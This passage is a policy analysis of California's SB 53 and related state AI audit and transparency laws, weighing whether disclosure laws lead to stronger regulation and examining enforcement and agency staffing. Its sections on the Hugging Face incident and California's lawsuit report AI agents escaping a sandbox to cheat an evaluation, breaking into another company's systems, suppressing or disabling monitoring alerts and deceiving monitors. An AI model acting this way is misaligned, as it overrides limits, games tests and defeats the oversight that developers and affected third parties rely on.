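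In the earlier example with invented numbers, an audit duty that did not rely on a filing lowered the probability of the stepping-stone account from 0.30 to 0.20. SB 315 should lower it by less. The example assumed that half of new audit laws on the stepping-stone path would visibly rely on a filing, but SB 315 has no findings section in which to cite one. If visible reliance is only 40% as likely as in the example under every account, the probability falls to about 0.26. Transcripts of the floor debates, or the sponsor's correspondence with developers, would be better evidence than the statute of whether the bill relied on a filing.

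### California's audit laws do not require audits

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire a verifier or "undergo a covered AI audit" as a condition of doing so. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore gives the mistaken impression that developers must now submit to audits.

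SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors whom it designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Designated organisations will send the agency and the Legislature annual reports on their methods and funding.

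AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, and registered auditors must meet independence rules. Neither law requires anything of a developer that never hires an auditor, so both get "none" for the level of obligation.

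SB 813 might still make audits hard to avoid. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit in line with an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, whatever the audit found. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, told McNerney in August that this could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation", because companies would buy them as protection against lawsuits. The worry is reasonable, but the effect depends on how judges treat the clause, which no court has yet had a chance to consider. OpenAI, a member of the alliance, still backed the bill.

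The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and voluntary, more demanding "advanced safety standards". Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and added a statement that nobody has to undergo an audit. The Senate had first passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, and it approved the final version by 37 to 0.

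### What the committee read

Both Californian bills were introduced too early for a filing to have inspired them. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* dates SB 813's introduction to 21 February 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the same date for AB 1405. AB 1405 already proposed to enrol auditors with the state. SB 813 originally proposed that private bodies certify AI systems and that the developers of certified systems gain some protection in court.

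An old bill can still pass because of something new, though. AB 1405 stalled in the Senate in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1405* (2025), and became law a year later. The best place to check whether filings persuaded legislators to revive it is the analysis that committee staff wrote for the 1 July 2026 hearing on SB 813, which the bills' authors had by then paired with AB 1405.

That analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), explains at length why California needs AI auditors without using any framework, transparency report or incident summary produced under SB 53. It mentions SB 53 only as existing law and as a bill that once contained an audit clause. Its examples of successful audits are of an airline booking program from the 1980s, Twitter's image-cropping tool, and software that predicts reoffending, which the news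 outlet ProPublica investigated. The staff say that AI audits have often followed "investigative journalism or public outcry".

Anthropic volunteered the main evidence about frontier models. The analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" and compared AI regulation to aircraft certification. It also quotes Anthropic's accompanying proposal to have independent evaluators publicly review each developer's risk reports. The right codes are therefore "voluntary disclosure" and "press report", although an essay that calls for a policy is closer to lobbying than to disclosure.

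This omission is more informative than the one in Illinois. California's incident reports are confidential, but companies post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so the staff could have cited those. Six months of these documents may have contained nothing useful, or the staff may have been updating an argument they first made in 2025.

The analysis gives a different reason for the two bills. It lists audit clauses in SB 53 and several other Californian bills since 2025, on subjects from companion chatbots to automated decisions about people, and reports that none of these clauses had become law. Business groups had objected that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. The committee's staff concluded that the state should deal with that objection first. Legislators seem to have learned this from their own failed bills and a lobbyists'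 letter.

| Bill | Level added for developers | Introduced | Main idea drafted | Information relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Verification | January 2025 | May 2026 | None; the text has no findings |
| California SB 813 | None; the state designates verifiers | February 2025 | 2025, in a different form | Voluntary disclosures and press reports, in a committee analysis |
| California AB 1405 | None; auditors must register | February 2025 | February 2025 | No filing existed when it was drafted |

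MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 10 September that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. The bill would impose transparency and outside audits on frontier developers nationwide and override new state rules on the same subjects, but it had not advanced. Their discussion draft, published in June, would have had licensed verifiers check developers twice a year. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the verifiers would have assessed whether a company's framework was adequate as well as whether the company had complied. That comes close to a conduct standard, although the draft would have left the verifiers to judge what was adequate.

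At a conference in February 2026, Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that the provisions removed from his bill, which included audits, could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He also said it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for a month. If audits do become compulsory, that will support the no-effect account at least as well as the stepping-stone account, because Wiener expected a change of governor to bring them back, and he made his prediction before anyone could have learned much from the filings. He may have been too cautious about the timing, since Newsom himself recommended compulsory independent testing that November.

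### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models seemed to be looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

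OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role in the event, and SB 53's reporting channel played no part in making it public. Constantin relays a Politico report that the incident fell outside existing disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four headings, explains why, even though the law defines catastrophic risk to include both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

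The headings on model weights and on loss of control both require "death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its models for a time, but nobody was hurt. The heading on harm from a catastrophic risk covers this kind of hack, but the hack was far too small to qualify.

The remaining heading, on deception, does not require injury. It covers a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", except in tests designed to elicit them. OpenAI's models were being tested, but MLex describes a cybersecurity test, so the exception may not have applied. It is harder to say whether the models deceived OpenAI. A model that escapes its sandbox through a flaw has bypassed a control but has not necessarily misled anyone. The heading also covers only what a model does to its own developer, and no heading mentions breaking into another company.

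A determined regulator could probably have argued that the escape counted as deception. But a reporting duty that depends on such an argument will produce few reports, because the developer is the first to decide whether to file.

Other parts of SB 53 didn't make the problem public either. Developers owe a transparency report only when they release a model, and these models were still being tested. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack, so a summary from the spring of 2026 might have mentioned the problem, but the summaries are confidential. They would be among the most useful evidence for judging the law. If OpenAI warned the state and nobody acted, the state had the right information and didn't use it, but if the summaries didn't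 mention the problem, the reporting requirement failed to produce the information at all.

Illinois's legislators had copied this weakness a few weeks earlier. Their amendment of 19 May uses the same four headings, with the same requirement of death or injury. If the final act kept that wording, as Davis Wright Tremaine's summary suggests, a repeat of the hack would not have to be reported in Illinois either. The legislators set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, shorter than California's 15 days, but they did not widen the range of events that must be reported.

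### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it called an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

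The proposed definition fits the gap closely because it has no injury threshold, protects outsiders, and explicitly covers the stage at which OpenAI's models escaped. It is also narrow, so it would not cover a model that deceived its developer for months but never touched another company's data. On the four-level scale, most of the request would extend disclosure, but a legal duty to monitor models and secure their development would be a modest conduct standard if the state decided how much monitoring and security was enough.

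OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask. Fortune pointed out that safeguards of this kind can be expensive, and that OpenAI had described its own security upgrades as "substantial engineering work". A company that has already paid for them loses little if the law requires them, and gains if its competitors have to pay too. OpenAI would therefore probably have made the request even if it had learned nothing new about the law's merits, though this doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

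A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also wrote to Congress about the matter. A letter is not a bill and gets no code of its own, but one from these officials could include information that the public can't see, because attorneys general enforce the transparency laws and California's receives whistleblower reports under SB 53. Such a letter would be rare public evidence of confidential reports if it relied on them rather than on the news about Hugging Face, which was available to any legislator. California's Attorney General is also investigating the incident and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. Documents he obtains by subpoena would not be statutory filings, so a bill based on them should get a separate code.

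### Did the law or the incident prompt the demand for repair?

One can read these events as an example of a stepping stone. Before SB 53, California had no official list of the AI incidents that developers must report. Once it had one, the omission of a serious event became news, and people could say which words to change. The request from OpenAI, a former opponent of the law, was specific enough to turn into an amendment. Newsom's November recommendations included wider incident reporting.

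The other reading is that the case for a follow-on bill came from the incident and not from the mandated disclosures. As far as information is concerned, this seems closer to the truth, because everything the public learned about the hack came from OpenAI's voluntary statements and from journalists. A bill to fix the definition would therefore be coded as citing those sources, not a statutory filing.

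The gap was also visible in the statute's text long before July 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that the narrow definition might limit what governments learn, and Tsalidis objected to the injury requirement for stolen weights. Illinois copied the definition anyway, and OpenAI asked for a change only after seeing from its own models what the definition missed. The delay suggests that a visible gap is not enough to bring about a repair.

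OpenAI's request for an amendment to SB 53 instead of a new law is little evidence for the first reading, with a likelihood ratio close to one. SB 53 exists under every account, including the one in which it makes no difference, and anybody who wanted new duties on frontier developers in California would naturally start by amending it. OpenAI's change of position was also much broader than SB 53. By September it was backing four Californian AI bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, and asking Congress for mandatory rules, although there was no federal transparency law with a gap to fix.

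Yet the incident can't explain everything either. Illinois had passed its audit requirement in May, before the hack. In June, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, had announced his joint plan with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405. SB 813 lost its standards and its commission three days after OpenAI's request, but it should have become stronger that summer if alarm about rogue models were driving California's legislation. The incident may have helped the weaker bill pass unanimously, but so may the removal of the parts its opponents disliked most.

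New York and Illinois offer a better test, because they have similar laws and had no part in the events in California. If they add break-ins at other companies to their lists of reportable incidents, while states without a transparency law do nothing, having a law to amend probably mattered. It probably didn't matter if Michigan or Massachusetts includes the same duty in its first transparency law just as quickly. Either way, the comparison would be weak evidence about the ratchet, which also predicts more rules after an alarming event.

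New bills on audits or standards in 2027 will be the fairest test of whether legislators use the filings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and expected other states to follow California. Sponsors will have a year or more of frameworks and transparency reports to draw on, as well as California's first annual account of incidents. If committee staff still build their case from essays and news stories, it won't be because the filings are too new. A bill that only fixes the definition of an incident would be a poor test, because its sponsors would cite the Hugging Face hack whether or not they had learned anything from the filings.

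## Enforcement actions

Enforcement shows whether anyone makes companies obey a transparency law, whereas follow-on bills show whether legislators learned anything from it. Enforcement can also reveal facts that no company would volunteer, since a developer controls the wording of its safety framework but not the questions in a subpoena.

On the stepping-stone path, the Attorney General's cases produce information and reveal gaps in the law, which legislators then close. If a judge dismissed a charge because nobody had been hurt, for example, legislators would know which words to amend. On the substitute path, the statute is more likely to go unenforced. Developers submit their documents, officials store them, and when something goes wrong the state cites them as proof that it already regulates AI. On the ratchet path, officials bring cases steadily and interpret the duties a little more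 broadly each time. They might begin with a developer that published no framework and end by treating every escape from a test environment as deception. If the law has no effect, officials pursue the same companies for the same conduct under laws they already had.

A regulator that is learning will interpret some duties more broadly, so broader interpretations alone don't show that a law is a ratchet. As with legislation, the test is whether officials also loosen requirements, for instance by no longer demanding a kind of report that has proved useless.

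For each case, an observer should record the law it relies on, what the case made public and, most importantly, where the lead came from. SB 53 should get some credit as a source of information if an incident report filed under it leads to a suit under consumer law, but not if a newspaper story leads to a suit under SB 53.

### Why a year without penalties proves little

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) give the background to California's November lawsuit, and neither mentions an earlier penalty under SB 53. Reporters would probably have mentioned a large penalty, but a small fine for a late document might not have made the news.

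A lack of penalties could mean that the companies complied or that nobody checked. It could also mean that the Attorney General's office phoned a company about a missing document and dropped the matter when the document appeared online. Some promises are also too vague to break, such as a promise to "consider" outside testing. Compliance is more believable here than it would be elsewhere because there are so few companies. Perhaps five large developers, all with good lawyers, could plausibly go a year without a clear breach, whereas if an inspector of ten thousand restaurants reported no violations in a year, we would conclude that the inspector hadn't done the inspections.

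Privacy law gives a rough idea of how long a first penalty takes. The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, and the Attorney General could enforce it from that July. The first public penalty came in August 2022, almost 32 months after the law took effect, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Before then, the office had been enforcing the act through warnings, which a count of penalties would not include. At the time, companies had 30 days after a warning to fix a violation, and in 2021 the office reported that three quarters of the companies it had warned had done so.

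Enforcement began sooner in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied from May 2018, some national authorities issued small fines that year, and the French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019. But the GDPR covers nearly every organisation in Europe, and dozens of authorities enforce it. The Californian act is a better comparison for SB 53, because the office that enforces SB 53 also enforced that act. At the Californian act's pace, the first penalty under SB 53 would come in about September 2028.

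The absence of penalties only slowly becomes evidence that a statute is dormant. Suppose an actively enforced statute has the same chance each month of producing its first penalty, with an average wait of 24 months. This number is invented, but it falls between the Californian and European delays. The chance of seeing no penalty after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/24) if the statute is actively enforced and 1 if it is dormant.

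| Months without a penalty | Chance under active enforcement | Likelihood ratio in favour of a dormant statute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 12 |

One year without penalties is only very weak evidence that enforcement is dormant. The calculation also assumes that there are violations to punish. If all the companies comply, even a vigilant regulator will impose no penalties, so five years without penalties would be no stronger evidence than one.

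### The Midas Project's allegations

Watching how officials respond to a credible accusation avoids this problem. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made at least two such accusations against OpenAI.

In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend, for any model at that risk level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. The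 Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and then decided what it meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would interpret a safety framework that way. If they don't, companies will benefit under SB 53 from writing vaguely. If a court ruled that ambiguous promises bind the company, every framework would become more enforceable without any change to the statute. Critics might call that a ratchet, although the state would only be enforcing what the company wrote.

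In September 2026 the group claimed that OpenAI had released models without assessments that its framework promised. This kind of claim should be easier to check, because anyone can compare a developer's framework with the summary of risk assessments it publishes for each new model. If a promised assessment is missing from the summary, the company either skipped it or failed to report it, and either would be hard to defend. Private watchdogs could therefore use the law's disclosures to find possible violations even if no official read the filings.

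Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for these duties, so a watchdog can't enforce them itself. Neither accusation proves that OpenAI broke the law, but each gives observers a date from which to measure how long the state takes to respond. If two years passed without any official answer, that would be better evidence of neglect than if nobody had complained. A public letter finding no violation would be evidence against neglect, because it would show that somebody had checked. Other developers could also learn from it how the state reads their frameworks.

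### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's best-known action against a frontier developer began with the Hugging Face hack. He announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. In its press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office described a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. The office named two new laws it was ready to enforce once they took effect, on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys containing chatbots, but did not name SB 53. The omission is weak evidence, but it would be odd if the office saw SB 53 as its main tool.

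On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Bonta filed it about seven weeks after the subpoena and less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the hack, which is very fast for privacy law.

California sued OpenAI even though it had financial reasons to be lenient. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that AI-related venture capital, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. If SB 53 turns out to be dormant, it will be hard to blame a general unwillingness to confront the industry.

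The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified parties whom the state may name later. Its caption cites two bodies of law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets public officials act against something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

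The state mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests its models. OpenAI had said it used secure environments and robust monitoring. According to the state, the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and continued despite evidence that it could not contain its models. The state says OpenAI missed signs of escape in the weeks before the hack and, by the company's own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that, in another incident, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

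OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole passwords might both count.

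The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents the company knows about and, according to NPR, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that he denied the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the hack. The state counters that in June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Pusateri also told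 the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has tested these claims. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that it believes them to be true but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. This would be a conduct standard, the third level on the four-level scale, imposed by a court on one company. The state could therefore skip verification and reach that level without a new statute. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged misconduct and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

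### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

The caption can't show whether the state accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. A caption normally cites only the law that creates the claim, so an SB 53 violation used this way would appear further inside the complaint, where the state lists the laws it says OpenAI broke. The state alleges "violations of California law" in its introduction without naming SB 53, and International Business Times UK describes both claims without mentioning the act, but neither omission rules out an SB 53 allegation. The state could also amend its complaint to add SB 53 after seeing more of OpenAI's records.

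It is easier to say how well the allegations would fit SB 53.

| Allegation against OpenAI | Closest duty in SB 53 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Broke its own internal policies | Follow the published safety framework | Well, if the policies were part of the framework |
| Misled the public about safeguards | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Well, if the statements concerned catastrophic risk |
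| Lost control of agents more than 80 times | Report critical safety incidents | Poorly, unless someone was hurt or a model deceived OpenAI in a reportable way |
| Discouraged employees from speaking up | Protect whistleblowers | Well, if the employees worked on assessing or managing critical risks |
| Gave thin answers to subpoenas | None | Not at all |

SB 53's clause on deception deserves more attention than it got after the hack. According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also notes that in October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The clause exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but it isn't obvious that agents working inside the company are in such a test. If they did disable monitoring by deceptive means,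 that looks like a better basis for an SB 53 charge than the hack. The state would still have to show that the agents actually suppressed alerts, not just that they could, and that catastrophic risk rose as a result.

The penalties give Bonta a reason to use SB 53 if it covers the conduct. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would total $400,000, while a single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately, and the claim for profits could be worth more than all the penalties. Even so, a prosecutor with strong evidence of an SB 53 violation would have little reason to leave it out. If Bonta never adds one, he probably thinks the act doesn't apply or that he can't prove a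 violation.

OpenAI's defence may be as informative as the state's claims. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that another statute clearly permits. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 already sets out what the state expects of frontier developers, and that a court should not add to it. The argument looks weak, because nothing in SB 53 permits poorly monitored tests. But if a judge accepted it, a mild statute would have blocked a stronger remedy that was otherwise available. That would be nearly conclusive evidence for the substitute path, and much better evidence than a politician's remark that the state has already acted.

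### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is also investigating the industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Myrow presents the inquiry as following the Hugging Face hack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the hack, so the hack may not have prompted it. Congress has not passed a transparency law for frontier models, so the FTC is presumably relying on its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices. If the inquiry leads to orders as strong as California's, that would suggest officials can manage without a transparency law. Myrow notes that FTC investigations can take years.

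The European Commission is in a stronger position than Bonta, who is complaining to a court about answers he considers useless. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and its requests for information date from that month. A request is not an accusation, and a company may answer it without the public learning anything. But if a company gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

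This makes Europe the better place to look for the stepping-stone pattern. If the Commission's questions lead it to revise the Code of Practice, and it explains what it learned, that would be fairly strong evidence of the pattern. A lack of fines by December 2026 would mean very little, because the Commission would have held its powers for only four months. France took twice as long to fine Google under a law with far more potential defendants.

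### When the first large case uses general law

The no-effect account predicts a large suit under consumer and nuisance law, because Bonta had these powers before SB 53 existed. Weeks before Newsom signed the act, Bonta told The San Francisco Standard in *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) that all antitrust, consumer-protection and criminal laws already applied to AI companies. He was also reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, a power he holds because the company began as a charity. That October, before SB 53 took effect, he announced in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions on safety.

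Other states have used similar laws without having a transparency law. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 under Florida's statute on deceptive and unfair practices, and also called the company's conduct a public nuisance. The legal theory is much the same as California's, but Florida's case is about different conduct, the harm ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. The case shows that a state can use general law against an AI company, but not how much a state without a transparency law would learn about secret tests.

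SB 53 also seems to have produced little of the information in California's suit. NPR reports that the state drew on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and the count of 80 came from what the company told Bonta's office, which the state presents as an admission. Incident reports under SB 53 go instead to the Office of Emergency Services. Some of the state's leads could have come from confidential filings or from whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, without the public knowing.

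Bonta may also have avoided SB 53 for reasons that would apply even if the law were working well. Courts have interpreted the Unfair Competition Law for decades, while nobody has yet argued in court over what SB 53 means. SB 53's publication and reporting duties carry civil penalties, but Bonta wants an order that changes how OpenAI works. A general consumer law is also harder to target for federal politicians who want to override state AI laws.

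On enforcement, then, the suit modestly favours the no-effect account over the stepping-stone account. It is also some evidence against the substitute account, because already having a mild AI law did not stop the state from seeking a much stronger remedy. It provides little evidence about the ratchet account, since an official trying to widen SB 53 would more likely have sued under it and asked the court to count every loss of control as a reportable incident.

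General law has a weakness that a transparency law could fix. If prosecutors build their cases from what companies choose to disclose, the most candid company becomes the easiest to sue. Mint notes that in September OpenAI adopted a policy of erring on the side of transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. Two months later, the state was citing the company's disclosures against it. The suit will add to the public's knowledge in one way, but will reduce it in another if OpenAI and its rivals now publish less. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet, but only if it covered incidents like these.

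The suit could still produce a fuller account of what happened through the exchange of evidence before trial, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow. A settlement could keep much of that evidence private. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack, and their next steps will help show how much SB 53 adds to enforcement. If states without transparency laws sue over the same tests and learn as much as California does, SB 53 will have added little. The comparison would be imperfect because California has the advantage of being OpenAI's home state.

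An earlier and easier check will be possible from January 2027, when California's first annual account of critical safety incidents is due. If it lists fewer than 80 incidents across all developers, some of the losses of control that OpenAI described to Bonta were never reported under SB 53 or fell outside the period the account covers. If it lists only two or three, the state will have learned far more about loss of control from one investigation than from a year of mandatory reports.

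## The powers, staff and budgets of the responsible agencies

Attorney General Bonta learned about OpenAI's 80 losses of control because he could demand answers and had lawyers to write the questions. An agency that only receives filings also needs staff to read them. Its budget and job titles show whether anyone is likely to do so, and both are public even when the filings are confidential. They are also easy to misread, because an agency can grow for reasons unrelated to how the law will develop.

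### Three ways an agency's reach can grow

Sometimes an agency starts to use a power that was already in its statute. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had enforcement powers that include testing general-purpose models and requiring companies to restrict or withdraw them. The European Parliament and the member states set that date when they passed the AI Act in 2024, so the start of these powers was not a new tightening of the rules, though it may have looked like one. All four accounts predict that scheduled powers will begin on time, so the likelihood ratio is close to one when they do. A failure to begin would be more informative. For example, if California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) never produced its annual summary of incidents, that would suggest that nobody meant to put the law into practice, as the substitute account predicts.

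Legislators can also pass a new law that gives the agency more power, or the agency can do more with its existing powers, for example by publishing guidance that no statute requires or hiring specialists to compare developers' filings. Both changes are signs that the transparency law is leading to further oversight, because somebody decided that the original arrangement was not enough, and an observer can then ask what persuaded them.

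Rulemaking is hard to classify under this scheme. When a statute tells an agency to design a reporting form, designing it is routine. But when a statute lets the agency add duties if it chooses to, a rule that adds a duty is much more like a new law, and an observer should count it as a new law.

### California's Office of Emergency Services

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes. Under SB 53 it also receives incident reports from developers and their summaries of the risks of using their models internally. According to the text of the act on Counsel Stack, a legal database, an incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved.

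The reporting channel was not ready when the law took effect. In late January 2026, Cal OES had posted contact details but no official reporting system, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. By May, the web page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* had a secure portal for developers and the public. The page gives no count of reports received.

The governor's budget for the fiscal year beginning in July 2026 proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES's work under SB 53, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May. The same agenda lists three posts and $668,000 for helping cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. Cal OES has 1,914 posts in total. In March, the committee reported that the estimates made while SB 53 was in the Legislature left out Cal OES's costs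 because of late amendments to the bill.

| California agency | Posts proposed for SB 53 | Money proposed for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 |
| Department of Justice, under the Attorney General | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Department of Technology | 1 | $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants, plus the cost of the post |

Two people may be enough to carefully read everything Cal OES receives. If five large developers each send a summary every three months, it will get 20 a year, plus reports of any incidents that meet the law's high threshold.

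Cal OES would have difficulty checking what developers report. The law's section on the agency requires it to review their incident reports but doesn't give it the power to demand more documents, test a model or visit a lab. The section also doesn't expressly require anyone to review the summaries of internal risks, which may be the most informative filings. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas and would have eight of the eleven proposed posts, so the state seems to have staffed the law more for enforcing it than for learning from it.

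The annual summary also depends on staffing. It must cover incidents that Cal OES has "reviewed", not all those it received, and Cal OES may choose whether to review reports from the public. If a member of the public reported a real incident and nobody read the report, the incident would not appear in the summary. Cal OES has no public record of incidents yet, because its first summary isn't due until January.

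Cal OES shows one small sign of technical ability. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, lists a member of its writing group, Michael Chen, as now working there. Cal OES would have little reason to hire someone who has written about how to implement frontier AI policy if it planned only to store documents. But one hire is weak evidence, and the report doesn't describe his job.

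### The Department of Technology's review of definitions

The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under the final version of SB 53, it may only offer guidance to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation.

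The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the criteria for the review. The department must consider international standards and align with any federal definition that serves the act's purposes. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether it is covered, and that outsiders can verify. Verifiable definitions would resolve a disagreement among outside observers over which developers exceed the current threshold.

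The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, before the Hugging Face hack. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, lists a report from the department for every January from 2027 to 2039 and gives no end date.

This review is a good place to look for a ratchet, because its recommendations could go either way. Training runs keep getting larger, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more models each year without any new decision. Under the statute, the definition should apply to models "at the frontier", so at some point the department should recommend a higher number. Doing so would be only modest evidence for the stepping stone, since the statute's wording already favors it. Keeping the old number after many unremarkable models had passed it would be better evidence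 for the ratchet. Some lawyers expect the law to cover more over time. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) told businesses in July that the definitions "will likely expand over time", before the department had recommended anything.

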